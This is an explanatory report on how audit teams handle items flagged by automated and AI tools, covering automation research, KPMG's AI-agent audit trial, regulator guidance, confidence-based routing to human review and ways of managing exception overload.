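# Human handling of exceptions in highly automated workflows: skill, attention and accountability in audit teams

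## What exception handling is and why it changes the human job

Exception handling is the work left to people when software processes most cases and passes on only the unusual or doubtful ones. In an audit team, it means reviewing, investigating and closing the items that an automated test flags in a company's records.

In a financial-statement audit, an independent accounting firm gathers evidence about the accounts a company publishes and gives an opinion on whether they are free of misstatements, from error or fraud, that could change the decisions of the people who use them. Materiality is the size at which a misstatement could do so. If materiality for a company is £1 million, a £400 invoice in the wrong month does not affect the opinion. But small errors can add up, so auditors plan their work around a lower figure, performance materiality, which leaves a margin for errors that nobody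 finds or corrects.

Associates, most in their first years in the profession, do the audit team's detailed testing. They match invoices to delivery records, check bank balances and ask the client's staff for explanations. Managers plan the work, review the associates' files and take on the harder accounting questions. The engagement partner signs the opinion and is responsible for the audit. According to The Irish Times, firms have traditionally billed clients for large teams of junior accountants under a few senior staff. The junior work is labour-intensive, but it also teaches associates what a company's ordinary records look like.

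### From samples to whole populations

Auditors have long tested large sets of records by sampling. If a retailer records 50,000 sales in a year and 50 of the entries are wrong, an auditor who draws 60 sales at random has about a 6% chance of drawing even one of the bad entries. A sample with no errors supports, with 95% confidence, the conclusion that fewer than about 5% of the sales are wrong, but it gives little evidence about rare errors.

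Full-population testing replaces the sample with an automated test of all 50,000 sales. Cath Burnet, head of audit at the accounting firm KPMG UK, calls this "quite a different level of assurance" (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250*). The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries have adopted, is more cautious. Under its *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023), a team that tests an entire population must still set performance materiality, because the tool may not address every assertion in the accounts. For example, testing all recorded sales cannot reveal any that were left out of the records.

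The change also affects the workload. An associate testing a sample of 60 has 60 items to examine, but in a full-population test the number depends on how many items the tool flags, and on a first run it can be very large. *Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics*, published by the UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes a typical case. A tool takes every credit to the revenue ledger and looks for a matching debit in cash or in debtors, the account for money that customers owe. Gift-card sales match neither account, so the tool flags them in bulk although nothing is wrong with them. The auditor adds gift cards to the expected matches and runs the tool again, and may then need separate evidence about the gift-card balance.

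Suppose the retailer's first run flags 3,000 sales, of which 2,500 are legitimate gift-card purchases. The second run flags only the other 500, and 40 of those contain a real error. The basic terms below refer to this example. A "control" is one of the company's own procedures for preventing or catching errors, such as requiring a second signature on large payments.

| Term | Meaning | At the retailer |
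|---|---|---|
| Flagged item | Any case that the system hands to a person, because it looks abnormal or because the system is unsure | 3,000 on the first run, 500 on the second |
| Outlier | A flagged item that does not match the auditor's first expectation, before anyone has checked the tool's set-up | The 3,000 |
| Exception | A flagged item that still points to a misstatement or control failure after someone has checked the tool's settings and data | The 500 |
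| Unflagged item | A case that the system closes without passing it to a person | 49,500 after the second run |
| False alarm | A flagged item that turns out to contain no error | The 2,500 gift-card sales and 460 of the exceptions |
| Missed error | A real error that the system did not flag, or that the reviewer cleared | 10 among the unflagged sales, plus any of the 40 that a reviewer wrongly clears |

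Usage outside this table varies. The FRC reserves "exception" for items that remain after a check of the tool's scope, parameters and data. The IAASB uses the word once the overall result fits the auditor's expectation for the population. Any item that then suggests a misstatement or a control deviation is an exception, even before it is investigated. Results that do not fit the expectation and need more analysis are "outliers". The American and Canadian audit bodies that the IAASB cites use the terms "notable items" and "items of audit interest". Researchers on office automation often use "exception" more widely, for any case that the software cannot finish without a person. Two firms that each report 500 exceptions may therefore have counted different things. In all of these usages, a person still has to find out whether an exception reflects an error.

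### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before auditors had such tools. She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where a computer runs normal operations and a human operator takes over in abnormal conditions.

She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient automates as much of their work as possible, leaving them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators get these tasks whether or not people do them well, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the operators.

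The operator now has to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over demands skill, and skill fades without use, which later writers call skill decay. A formerly expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They build this knowledge by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching alone does not replace practice. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

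Even a skilled operator may not know what the process is doing or where it is heading. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this and decides on minimal information. Operators also tend to be called in when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

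Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that a person monitoring a source on which very little happens can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. A deeper problem is that a company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the computer's rules in real time, so he or she can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

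Bainbridge drew on other people's studies rather than running an experiment for the paper, and none of her cases was an office. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and found that this research mostly concerns the control of complex machinery, often in emergencies. They caution against applying its findings directly to business processes, though some of its categories, such as skill decay, seem relevant to them.

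Some of the argument does not apply to auditors. Their work involves no delicate hand control, and they rarely have to correct a failure within seconds. An associate can stop, reopen a file and telephone the warehouse. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", although the reporting deadline puts auditors under some time pressure. The points about knowledge seem to apply better. An auditor who has not worked through a client's ordinary transactions has a weaker basis for judging a strange one.

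### Attention, skill and accountability

Exception handling can create problems of attention, skill and accountability in an audit team, and a firm can solve one of them without solving the others.

Attention can lapse even when an auditor has the necessary skill. Suppose an associate at the retailer opens the 500 exceptions. The first 60 are late postings and returned goods, and each takes a few minutes to explain. The next is a sale to a customer who does not exist, but the client's staff explain it as a late posting too. The associate knows how to expose a fictitious customer, but after 60 harmless items he may accept the explanation and move on.

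Another associate gives the same sale her full attention but lacks the skill to judge it. She has never matched ordinary sales to delivery notes, because software has done that since she joined. The delivery note for this sale has no carrier's reference, and she cannot tell whether that is odd for this retailer. Her predecessors would have known from checking hundreds of routine, correct sales.

If the false sale is one of the 10 that the tool never flagged, no associate will have seen it, and the question becomes who is accountable. Developers built the tool, a manager approved its settings and the engagement partner signed the opinion. Mark Babington of the FRC, the regulator, told the press in November 2026, "Whatever technology a firm uses, the auditor remains accountable." *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (FRC, 2026) lists a human in the loop among its safeguards. The partner is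 then in a similar position to Bainbridge's operator, who has a great deal of responsibility but little opportunity to acquire the knowledge it requires.

### How far audit has gone

In 2026 KPMG ran AI agents through all phases of a large UK audit, which according to The Irish Times no firm had done before. An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with limited instruction. The experiment, called Project Exponential, ran alongside KPMG's conventional audit of the same accounts. The company audited was an unnamed member of the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies on the London Stock Exchange. KPMG used more than 100 agents (Ingham writes of "dozens"), which a team had built in four months. The agents gathered, analysed and documented data, drafted conclusions and suggested next steps to one another. In the spring, Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced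 AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) had reported the firm's plan to pilot agents that choose and launch other agents.

Staff still set the agents' objectives, supplied information about the business and its previous audits, checked the work periodically and challenged the conclusions before finalising the opinion. This went beyond exception handling because staff did not simply wait for the agents to flag something. The team included two partners, a director, senior managers and junior staff, but KPMG would not disclose its size. A partner signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on it for its formal opinion on the accounts.

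In one area, a person had to step in after an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. Burnet doesn't say how anyone noticed. This matters because the results of a parallel run can be compared with those of a second team that has audited the same company by ordinary means, a safeguard that a live run would lack. Burnet also said that her auditors' technical knowledge and understanding of the business had been "really key". Presumably most of them gained that knowledge on conventional audits, as Bainbridge's former manual operators had gained theirs at the controls.

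KPMG reported all of these results itself, and it hopes to offer such audits to clients. Burnet said the agents' work agreed with the normal audit in most cases and went much deeper in several. The press reports give no count of disagreements, false alarms or missed errors, and KPMG had not answered a request for further details when ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* appeared. The FRC received a high-level overview. KPMG plans to extend the project to up to 20 larger audits. Burnet does not think the technology is ready for thousands of audits, and she said few companies have data clean enough for the agents to use.

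Most audit departments are much less advanced. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) polled 743 audit professionals during a webinar about internal audit, which checks a company's processes from within. Some 93% of audit leaders reported at least some use of AI. While 60% of respondents used it to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, only 30% used it for audit testing, which produces flagged items. In a second release, Gartner (2026) reported on a May poll of 161 chief audit executives. Only 15% of departments had defined, organised uses of AI, and about half of the respondents reported individual, ad hoc use. Both releases give 93% for adoption and 38% for departments with an AI strategy, so the two samples may overlap and the results only weakly confirm each other.

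In an earlier survey, conducted in August 2025, Gartner (2026) found that 83% of 119 chief audit executives were piloting or using AI. The samples and wording differ, so the ten-point gap can't be read as a rise in use. None of these figures covers the external audit firms that sign opinions on published accounts. Webinar attendees may also be keener on new tools than their colleagues, in which case the 30% for audit testing is more likely to be too high than too low, even for internal audit.

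## Deciding which cases the system closes and which reach a person

Before an audit team runs an automated test, somebody has to decide how much of the work the software will finish alone. At the retailer, the tool could match each sale to a payment and leave every judgement to an associate, or it could close 49,500 sales without showing them to anyone. Closing those sales automatically saves far more time, but associates then know less about them, and fewer people can notice when the tool is wrong.

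### The stages of a task

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages that software can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. Vu and colleagues give business examples of these stages. A dashboard of sales figures presents information, a program analyses it by finding patterns in large data sets, and an expert system supports the decision by recommending a course of action. Their examples of the acting stage are physical, such as assembly-line robots. In an audit, the nearest equivalent is probably a program that emails a customer to confirm a balance, or marks a test as complete in the audit file.

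Software can also do more or less within a stage. At the deciding stage, it may offer a person several options, carry out one option unless the person vetoes it, or act with nobody involved. A firm can choose a different level of automation for each stage, so the retailer's tool might analyse every sale but leave all the decisions to people.

### What people lose when software does more

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system to help them, then made the system fail. They also measured participants' situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening, what it meant and what was likely to follow. Participants with low awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley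 and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from actively working on the information to passively receiving it.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments of this kind, from fields such as aviation and process control. Each compared at least two degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the software took over later stages or did more within a stage. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if the outcome rose with every step up in automation and −1 if it fell with every step.

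| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistently an outcome rose or fell, not by how much. A one-second gain counts the same as a one-minute gain if both were statistically significant. The evidence for better routine performance is strong, while the results for workload and awareness are borderline. Results also differ between experiments. In the 1995 navigation study, more automation went with worse awareness and slower recovery (−0.84 for each) and made no difference to workload. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), more automation went with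 better awareness and a higher workload.

The losses were greatest when the software began to choose the action. Six of the experiments compared software that only helps people understand a situation with software that also selects a response. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is less reliable because only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people keep track of the situation while choosing the action themselves.

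Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so researchers should derive design principles from what they observe in complex systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model and argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of it can address some of the doubts about its use in design.

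The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students, and none of the tasks was an audit. The breakdown tests also studied a less dangerous kind of failure, in which the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. Everyone notices when an audit tool stops working, but they may not notice when it keeps running and closes the case on a false sale. The awareness results are more relevant to auditors because they include errors in which people followed wrong advice or missed a problem that the automation had not flagged, but these results are also among the weaker ones.

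How people use the time they save may also matter. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers of automated cars were less aware than manual drivers when they turned to other tasks. An associate who works on another client's file while the tool runs is in a similar position, although audit work is less urgent than driving. Automation also doesn't always reduce workload. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings, with some studies reporting about the same workload as in manual driving.

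A team that tests a full population can hardly avoid letting software decide some cases, since nobody will judge 50,000 sales one by one. The team can still choose which kinds of sale the software may close and which conditions send a case to a person.

### Three triggers

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule. The retailer's auditors might ask to see every sale above £10,000 in the last week of the year. Anyone can check that the tool applied the rule, and the same sale always gives the same result. The FRC regards fixed rules, such as rules on when a tool needs human authorisation, as a useful complement to language models, whose behaviour is not fully predictable. But a rule covers only the cases its author thought of, and an employee who learns the limit can stay under it by recording two false sales of £9,000.

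An anomaly score measures how far a case departs from the pattern of the others. A large cash sale at 3 a.m. in a shop that closes at six would score highly even if nobody had written a rule about opening hours. But many unusual sales are genuine, and a fictitious sale that resembles the shop's ordinary sales scores low. So does an error that the till repeats thousands of times, because by then it is part of the pattern. The team also has to set the threshold score above which the tool flags a case, which largely determines how many cases people must investigate.

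Language models have made it practical to use the system's own low stated confidence as a third trigger. A model can read a contract and give an answer with a confidence of, say, 60%, or it can return the question to a person. This suits documents because no one can write a rule for every way of wording a clause. It works only if the model's stated confidence is lower when its answer is wrong.

### The FRC's contract-review example

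The FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI describes a hypothetical firm that uses a language model to choose which of a client's contracts to test. Auditors who test revenue often select a sample of contracts based on risk, and the firm wants to improve that selection.

The tool first divides the contracts into numbered passages so that it can cite its sources. A language model then extracts any passage that may indicate a risk of misstated revenue. Some indicators are plain, such as the word "refund" or a contract length over a set limit. Others need evaluation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time, which affects when the company may record the revenue. The model evaluates each of these in a separate step with its own prompt. Another component then adds up the indicators to give the contract a risk score, using weights that the firm's accounting specialists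 helped to set. Unlike an anomaly score, this score is based on known signs of risk, so a typical contract can score highly.

Contracts that score above the threshold go to the auditor, who can see which indicators each one contains and tests it in detail. Suppose a refund right adds 3 points, a variable price 4 and a long term 2, and the threshold is 5. A contract with a refund right and a variable price scores 7, so the auditor tests it. A contract with only a long term scores 2 and stays out of the sample.

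The prompts also instruct the model to ask for human judgement when it is not confident about how to extract or evaluate a passage. The firm gives its auditors written criteria for answering these requests. Most tools of this type have control points, defined moments when the process stops for a person to review or authorise something. The FRC calls the control points in this tool dynamic, meaning that they occur only if the tool asks for human judgement. Auditors review whether the output as a whole fits what they know about the company, but the firm does not require them to check the classification of each contract.

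The system is weakest when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose a contract has a variable price and also lets the customer return unsold goods, but calls this right "stock rebalancing". If the model confidently classifies the clause as a delivery term, the contract scores 4 instead of 7 and no one reviews it.

The FRC is aware that models can sound confident when they are wrong. Before releasing the tool, its hypothetical firm tests it on ambiguous contracts to see whether the model passes them to a person. This test is sensible, but it covers only contracts that somebody has already recognised as ambiguous. The "stock rebalancing" clause might look clear to the person assembling the tests. The firm also tries contracts that use different terminology and contracts that contain each of the risk indicators, which seems more likely to expose that error.

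The FRC's other answer, after release, is to train auditors to watch, while testing the selected contracts, for signs that the tool is sorting badly or that the other contracts carry more risk than expected. The FRC's list of misuses includes an auditor's belief that they have no responsibility for the contracts below the threshold. But sampling those contracts would give auditors direct evidence about them, whereas reading only the selected ones gives indirect evidence. The FRC calls performance in testing "a good proxy" for performance in use, which is reasonable if the client's contracts resemble the test contracts but less so if they are unusual. Other audit procedures on the same revenue may also catch what this one misses.

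### How well stated confidence tracks errors

In a clinical audit, a reviewer checks a patient's records against a medical standard. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 16 AI systems on 750 such cases. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the records, chose one of four verdicts (yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate") and stated its confidence as a percentage.

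The researchers used AUROC to measure how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case the system got right has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen case it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1. The 16 systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

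Even in the half of cases where they stated the most confidence, the best systems were wrong about one time in six and the worst about one in four. Some systems also hardly varied their stated confidence. The Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so a reviewer cannot use confidence to rank those cases.

Longer tasks give further reason for caution. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in only 31% of the runs. A language model annotated the runs, and because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often agents raise problems in general. In these runs, however, a team waiting for the agents to report trouble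 would usually have heard nothing. Wang and colleagues judged that a separate checker reading the unused evidence could have caught most of the errors. The FRC likewise suggests using one model to review another's work and pass doubtful output to a person.

### Why accuracy does not predict the human workload

A firm choosing between two tools will probably look first at how often each is right. Chatrath and colleagues show why this is a poor guide to the number of reviewers it will need. They set a target of 76% correct verdicts for the whole arrangement, with people included, and worked out how many cases each system would have to send to a person. The calculation is:

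overall reliability = (share closed by the system × its accuracy on those cases) + (share sent to people × their accuracy)

The researchers used half of the cases to calculate the accuracy and AUROC in the table and to choose each system's confidence cut-off. They then tested each cut-off on the other half to find the share of cases that would go to human review.

| System | Correct with no review | AUROC of stated confidence | Cases sent to people |
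|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 33.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 differ by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 would send people about a third more cases to review (392 per 1,000, compared with 296 for Sonnet). Sonnet's wrong answers more often had lower confidence, so a smaller set of low-confidence cases contained enough of them. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12) to AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

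A better confidence signal does not always reduce human review. MiniMax and Qwen were equally accurate and Qwen's AUROC was higher, but Qwen sent nearly twice as many cases to people. A team can set the cut-off only between confidence values that the system produces, and Qwen's nearest usable cut-off was much stricter than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced only five different values, and the only cut-off that met the target sent every case to a person.

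Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would resolve 90% of cases correctly, but had nobody review the cases in the study. The results depend on this assumption. With the cut-offs unchanged, Sonnet would still meet the target if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would meet it only if they were right about 81% of the time. The assumption also explains the alarming result that every system would send more than 90% of cases to people at a target of 85%. The researchers added a five-point safety margin when choosing cut-offs, so they were aiming for 90%, the most that reviewers could deliver at the assumed accuracy.

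Going by the published figures, Sonnet would have closed about 264 of the 375 test cases alone and been wrong on roughly 43 of those. No audit firm would accept that error rate for the retailer's sales, and none should need to. Matching a sale to a payment is much easier than diagnosing kidney injury from a patient's file, so the percentages do not apply to ledger testing. The relationship between confidence and workload probably does hold for contract review, where a model also checks long documents against a professional standard.

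### Questions to answer before fixing the division

A team should be able to answer these questions before it lets a tool close cases:

- Which stages does the software take over for each kind of transaction? The retailer's auditors might let it close small card sales, but have it only gather and match the records for large sales near the year end.
- Which errors would set off none of the triggers? The team can run misstatements from earlier audits through the tool and see which ones it closes.
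- If the tool is confidently wrong, what else in the audit would reveal it? If no other procedure covers the same balance, there is a case for sending more items to people.
- Did the firm test the cut-off on cases that it had not used to choose it? Chatrath and colleagues found that only 46% of their cut-offs met the target on new cases when they left out the safety margin, against 95% with it.
- How often do the firm's own reviewers reach the right answer on the cases they receive? An assumed 90% may be too generous for difficult cases, which are the ones a good trigger selects.
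- What would reopen the decision? The FRC suggests certifying a tool again after an update that materially changes its performance, or before using it on a materially different task. A client that moves from shop sales to long-term contracts may need a new division even if the software has not changed.

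## Keeping the number of flagged items within what a team can investigate

Once a team has chosen its triggers, it has to find out how many items they will flag for people to review. Even a good test can flag more than the team can investigate, because most ledgers contain few errors.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 journal entries, the individual records that make up its accounts, and 200 of them are wrong. The audit team runs a test that flags 90% of the wrong entries and 1% of the correct ones. The test catches 180 errors and raises 9,998 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, the 10,178 flagged items would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work to investigate.

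The team could instead set a higher threshold, at which the test flags 70% of the wrong entries and 0.1% of the correct ones.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 180 | 140 |
| False alarms | 9,998 | about 1,000 |
| All flagged items | 10,178 | about 1,140 |
| Share of flagged items that are errors | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| Hours at 15 minutes each | about 2,540 | about 285 |
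| Errors not flagged | 20 | 60 |

At the higher threshold, the team spends about two hours for each error it finds. At the lower threshold, it would find 40 more errors but spend about 2,260 more hours, or 56 hours for each extra error. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what other audit work can reveal about the unflagged entries.

### Why a good test produces mostly false alarms

The share of flagged items that are errors is called precision. It depends on the test's recall (the share of errors that it flags), its false-alarm rate (the share of correct entries that it flags) and the prevalence of errors in the ledger:

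precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ [(prevalence × recall) + ((1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)]

In the example, 0.02% of the entries are wrong, so precision at the lower threshold is only 1.8%. If 5% were wrong, the same test would have a precision of 83%. A supplier's precision figure means little unless the supplier also gives the prevalence of errors in its test data. Overall accuracy is even less useful. The test at the lower threshold classifies 99% of the entries correctly, but a tool that flagged nothing would classify 99.98% correctly.

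Researchers call any flagged item an "exception" and having too many to investigate "exception overload". Internal auditors have struggled with it for 30 years, according to Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025) in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*. Continuous auditing means running automated tests on a company's records throughout the year. In pilot projects reported in 2006 and 2008, continuous auditing systems produced more alerts than the audit departments could follow up. Some researchers suggested turning alarms off. Svanberg and colleagues believe that overload explains why few organisations use continuous auditing, although they mention other obstacles, such as difficulty extracting data from company systems.

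The same problem could now affect more teams because software companies sell tools that test whole ledgers. MindBridge, for example, says its May 2026 release applies a library of algorithms to every transaction in the general ledger. A long list of false alarms takes time to investigate and may make reviewers less attentive.

### Checking the set-up first

The FRC puts more of the blame on how auditors set up their tools. Many auditors told the regulator that they struggled with large numbers of outliers, but most of them thought poor initial scoping was the usual cause. They found the number manageable once they understood the tool's parameters, the settings that define a normal entry. Svanberg and colleagues instead blame the rarity of errors and the use of fixed rules to find them.

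Both causes can affect the same test. Suppose the company in the example also sells gift cards, and 40,000 of its entries record purchases made with them. If the team forgets to include gift cards among the expected matches, as in the FRC's example, the first run flags about 50,000 items. Correcting the setting removes about 40,000 of them at once, leaving the original 10,178, which a correctly configured test also flags.

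The FRC issued its guidance in August 2021, and the IAASB's 2023 paper follows it closely. Neither is binding. Together they describe roughly this procedure:

1. **Check that the test suits the data.** The team needs to know how the client records its transactions and whether the data are complete and accurate. If a change of computer system spoiled three months of records, the team can test those months separately. It can clean the data first, but too much cleaning could remove the errors it is looking for.
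2. **Set an expectation.** The team decides what a normal entry looks like and what would indicate a misstatement.
3. **Run the test.** If the overall result fits the expectation, the team can start investigating the exceptions. If there are far more flagged items than expected, it treats them as outliers and looks for the reason.
4. **Ask whether the result reflects the company or a badly set tool.** The team examines the outliers, discusses them with management and looks at the underlying data again.
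5. **Refine the settings and run the test again.** The team repeats this until it is satisfied that the remaining items deserve investigation.
6. **Stratify the exceptions.** If they are a mixture, the team sorts them into groups of similar items, for example by value or date.
7. **Investigate every exception or a representative sample.** The IAASB allows a sample if it gives a reasonable basis for a conclusion about all the exceptions in the group.
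8. **Evaluate the results.** If the team still cannot tell whether the accounts contain a misstatement, it may need other tests on the original population.

The gift-card case shows why the fifth step can create work elsewhere. Matching a sale to cash or debtors is useful evidence because the auditors have already tested those balances. Matching a sale to the gift-card balance proves much less unless the auditors have separate evidence about that balance, because an employee could hide a false sale there.

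Stratifying the flagged items can save a lot of time. Suppose that 700 of the 1,140 items flagged at the higher threshold date from the day of a system change and lack the same reference number. Checking a sample may be enough to establish that they share one harmless cause. The team can then use the time saved to examine 40 large entries from the last week of the year one by one.

The FRC warns auditors who sample from sub-populations not to leave an untested amount above materiality in any one line of the accounts. If materiality is £1 million, a team cannot ignore 9,000 flagged revenue entries just because they average £150, since they add up to £1.35 million.

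The number of items a team must investigate also depends on the purpose of the test. At the planning stage, the team uses tests to find risks, and the IAASB accepts that the team may not need to pursue every unusual item. In the IAASB's example, a chart shows unexpectedly high sales in some months, and the sales director explains that a new bonus plan rewarded those sales. The auditor concludes that the risk of fictitious sales has risen and plans further tests. But a team can't shorten its queue just by calling a test "planning", because it would then lack the evidence about individual entries that the test should have supplied.

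The FRC's guidance excludes tools that use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The IAASB's guidance covers a wider range of technology, though it may not suit more complex tools. Checking the set-up is also sensible for those tools, but correcting it may be harder. A team can add gift cards to a list of expected matches in minutes, whereas a model trained on past data may need retraining.

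### Improper reasons for changing the settings

The FRC and the IAASB both list three improper reasons for changing a test's settings. Neither explains how a reviewer would recognise these reasons in the audit file, but the example suggests some possible signs.

| Improper reason | What the team should do instead | Possible sign in the audit file |
|---|---|---|
| To reduce the work | Revise the audit plan to obtain enough time and staff | The number of flagged items falls from 10,178 to 1,140, which fits the 300 hours left in the budget, and the team has recorded no new facts about the client between the runs |
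| To produce the same number as last year | Set the expectation mainly from an understanding of the company this year | The number is almost the same as last year's although the company has opened an online shop |
| To reduce the number of exceptions caused by poor data | Correct the data before running the test | The second run ignores entries with no date, and the team used the same faulty data file both times |

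None of these signs proves that the team acted improperly. It might have had good reasons for the higher threshold but recorded them badly. A team can protect itself by keeping the results of every run and noting what it learned before each change.

The ban on reducing the work artificially limits how far a team can use the threshold to control its workload. Cutting the work from 2,540 hours to 285 is acceptable if the team can explain why the higher threshold, together with its other work, still gives enough evidence. A shortage of staff is not a sufficient reason. The explanation will be more convincing if the team writes it before seeing how many items the test flags.

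### Suspicion scores

If a correctly set test still flags too many items, the team can rank them and investigate the most suspicious first. In *Exceptional exceptions*, Issa (2013) weighted each of a company's controls by its risk. An entry's suspicion score is the sum of the weights of the controls it violates. If a missing second approval counts 5 and posting after the month closed counts 3, an entry with both faults scores 8.

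Li, Chan and Kogan (2016) later developed this idea in *Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment*, combining the rules using belief functions, a mathematical way of weighing uncertain evidence. As auditors investigate the highest-ranked items, the software uses their findings to update the scores. Svanberg and colleagues accept that this works clearly better than choosing items at random, but they consider the system complicated to set up, and the scores become harder to interpret as the software updates them.

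*Multidimensional audit data selection (MADS)* (No, Lee and colleagues, 2019) filters the items before ranking them. An earlier presentation by Dauksas and No (2016) explains the steps. Software first looks for outliers in the whole population. If it finds too many, a second set of tests, tailored to the industry and type of transaction, picks out those most likely to be a problem. Auditors then rank these by suspicion score, weighted using their own knowledge or estimated probabilities. They may also sample the entries that the first two steps discarded, to check that the filters work. *Full Population Testing* (Freiman, Kim and Vasarhelyi, 2022) later applied the method to changes in general-ledger balances.

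Svanberg and colleagues also describe a test by Rozario and Issa in the internal audit department of a US county, which was looking for duplicate payments. The department's software had flagged 6,980 items, of which only seven were real duplicates. After the items were ranked, auditors could expect to find four of the seven by examining 800 items. A random sample of 800 would have contained fewer than one on average. With only seven duplicates, the result might have been quite different in another county.

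Wei, Cho and colleagues point out that suspicion scores, like the fixed rules behind them, are unlikely to reveal a problem that the auditors overlooked. They tested methods that look for unusual entries without a prior description of an error, but these can also overload auditors, because many unusual entries are harmless. In *Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing*, Tojiboyev (2025) proposes using confirmed misstatements to write new rules and update old ones. That would help with repeated errors, but only if auditors had found the first one.

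A combination of rules can also miss payments that fall just outside its limits and flag legitimate ones. Svanberg and colleagues imagine a purchasing system that flags payments above $50,000 and suppliers less than two years old. It would miss a payment of $49,999 to a supplier that is 25 months old, but flag a legitimate $75,000 purchase from a new technology company on both counts. The auditors would have to rerun the test to find out how many flags a $75,000 limit would produce.

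A team using a rule-based system can control how many flagged items it investigates by stopping after, say, the first 800 on any ranked list. Svanberg and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that auditors must redesign such a system to control its volume. However, the team lacks an estimate of how likely each item is to be an error. An entry with a score of 8 is not necessarily twice as likely to be wrong as one with a score of 4.

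### Thresholds at the Swedish pensions board

Svanberg and colleagues tried to supply that estimate at Sweden's National Government Employee Pensions Board. About 250 employers send the board employment records, and it needs to know when someone leaves a job to calculate their pension correctly. Some employers fail to report departures or report ones that did not happen.

The data covered 131,039 people, with more than 130 indicators for each, though many applied only to particular groups of employees. In 6,538 cases, about 5%, somebody had later added or removed a leaving date. The researchers treated these corrections as known errors.

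The researchers trained XGBoost, a machine-learning program that builds a series of decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. It estimates the probability that each record contains an error. They trained it on nine tenths of the records and tested it on the other tenth, then repeated this until they had used every record for testing. Auditors can choose any probability as the threshold for flagging a record.

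In the table below, precision and recall are the published results. The other columns are calculated from them, so most of the figures are approximate.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Records flagged | Known errors found | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26% | 70% | 17,600 | 4,580 | 4,400 |
| 0.20 | 36% | 51% | 9,260 | 3,330 | 2,320 |
| 0.30 | 53% | 29% | 3,580 | 1,900 | 890 |
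| 0.40 | 65% | 23% | 2,310 | 1,500 | 580 |
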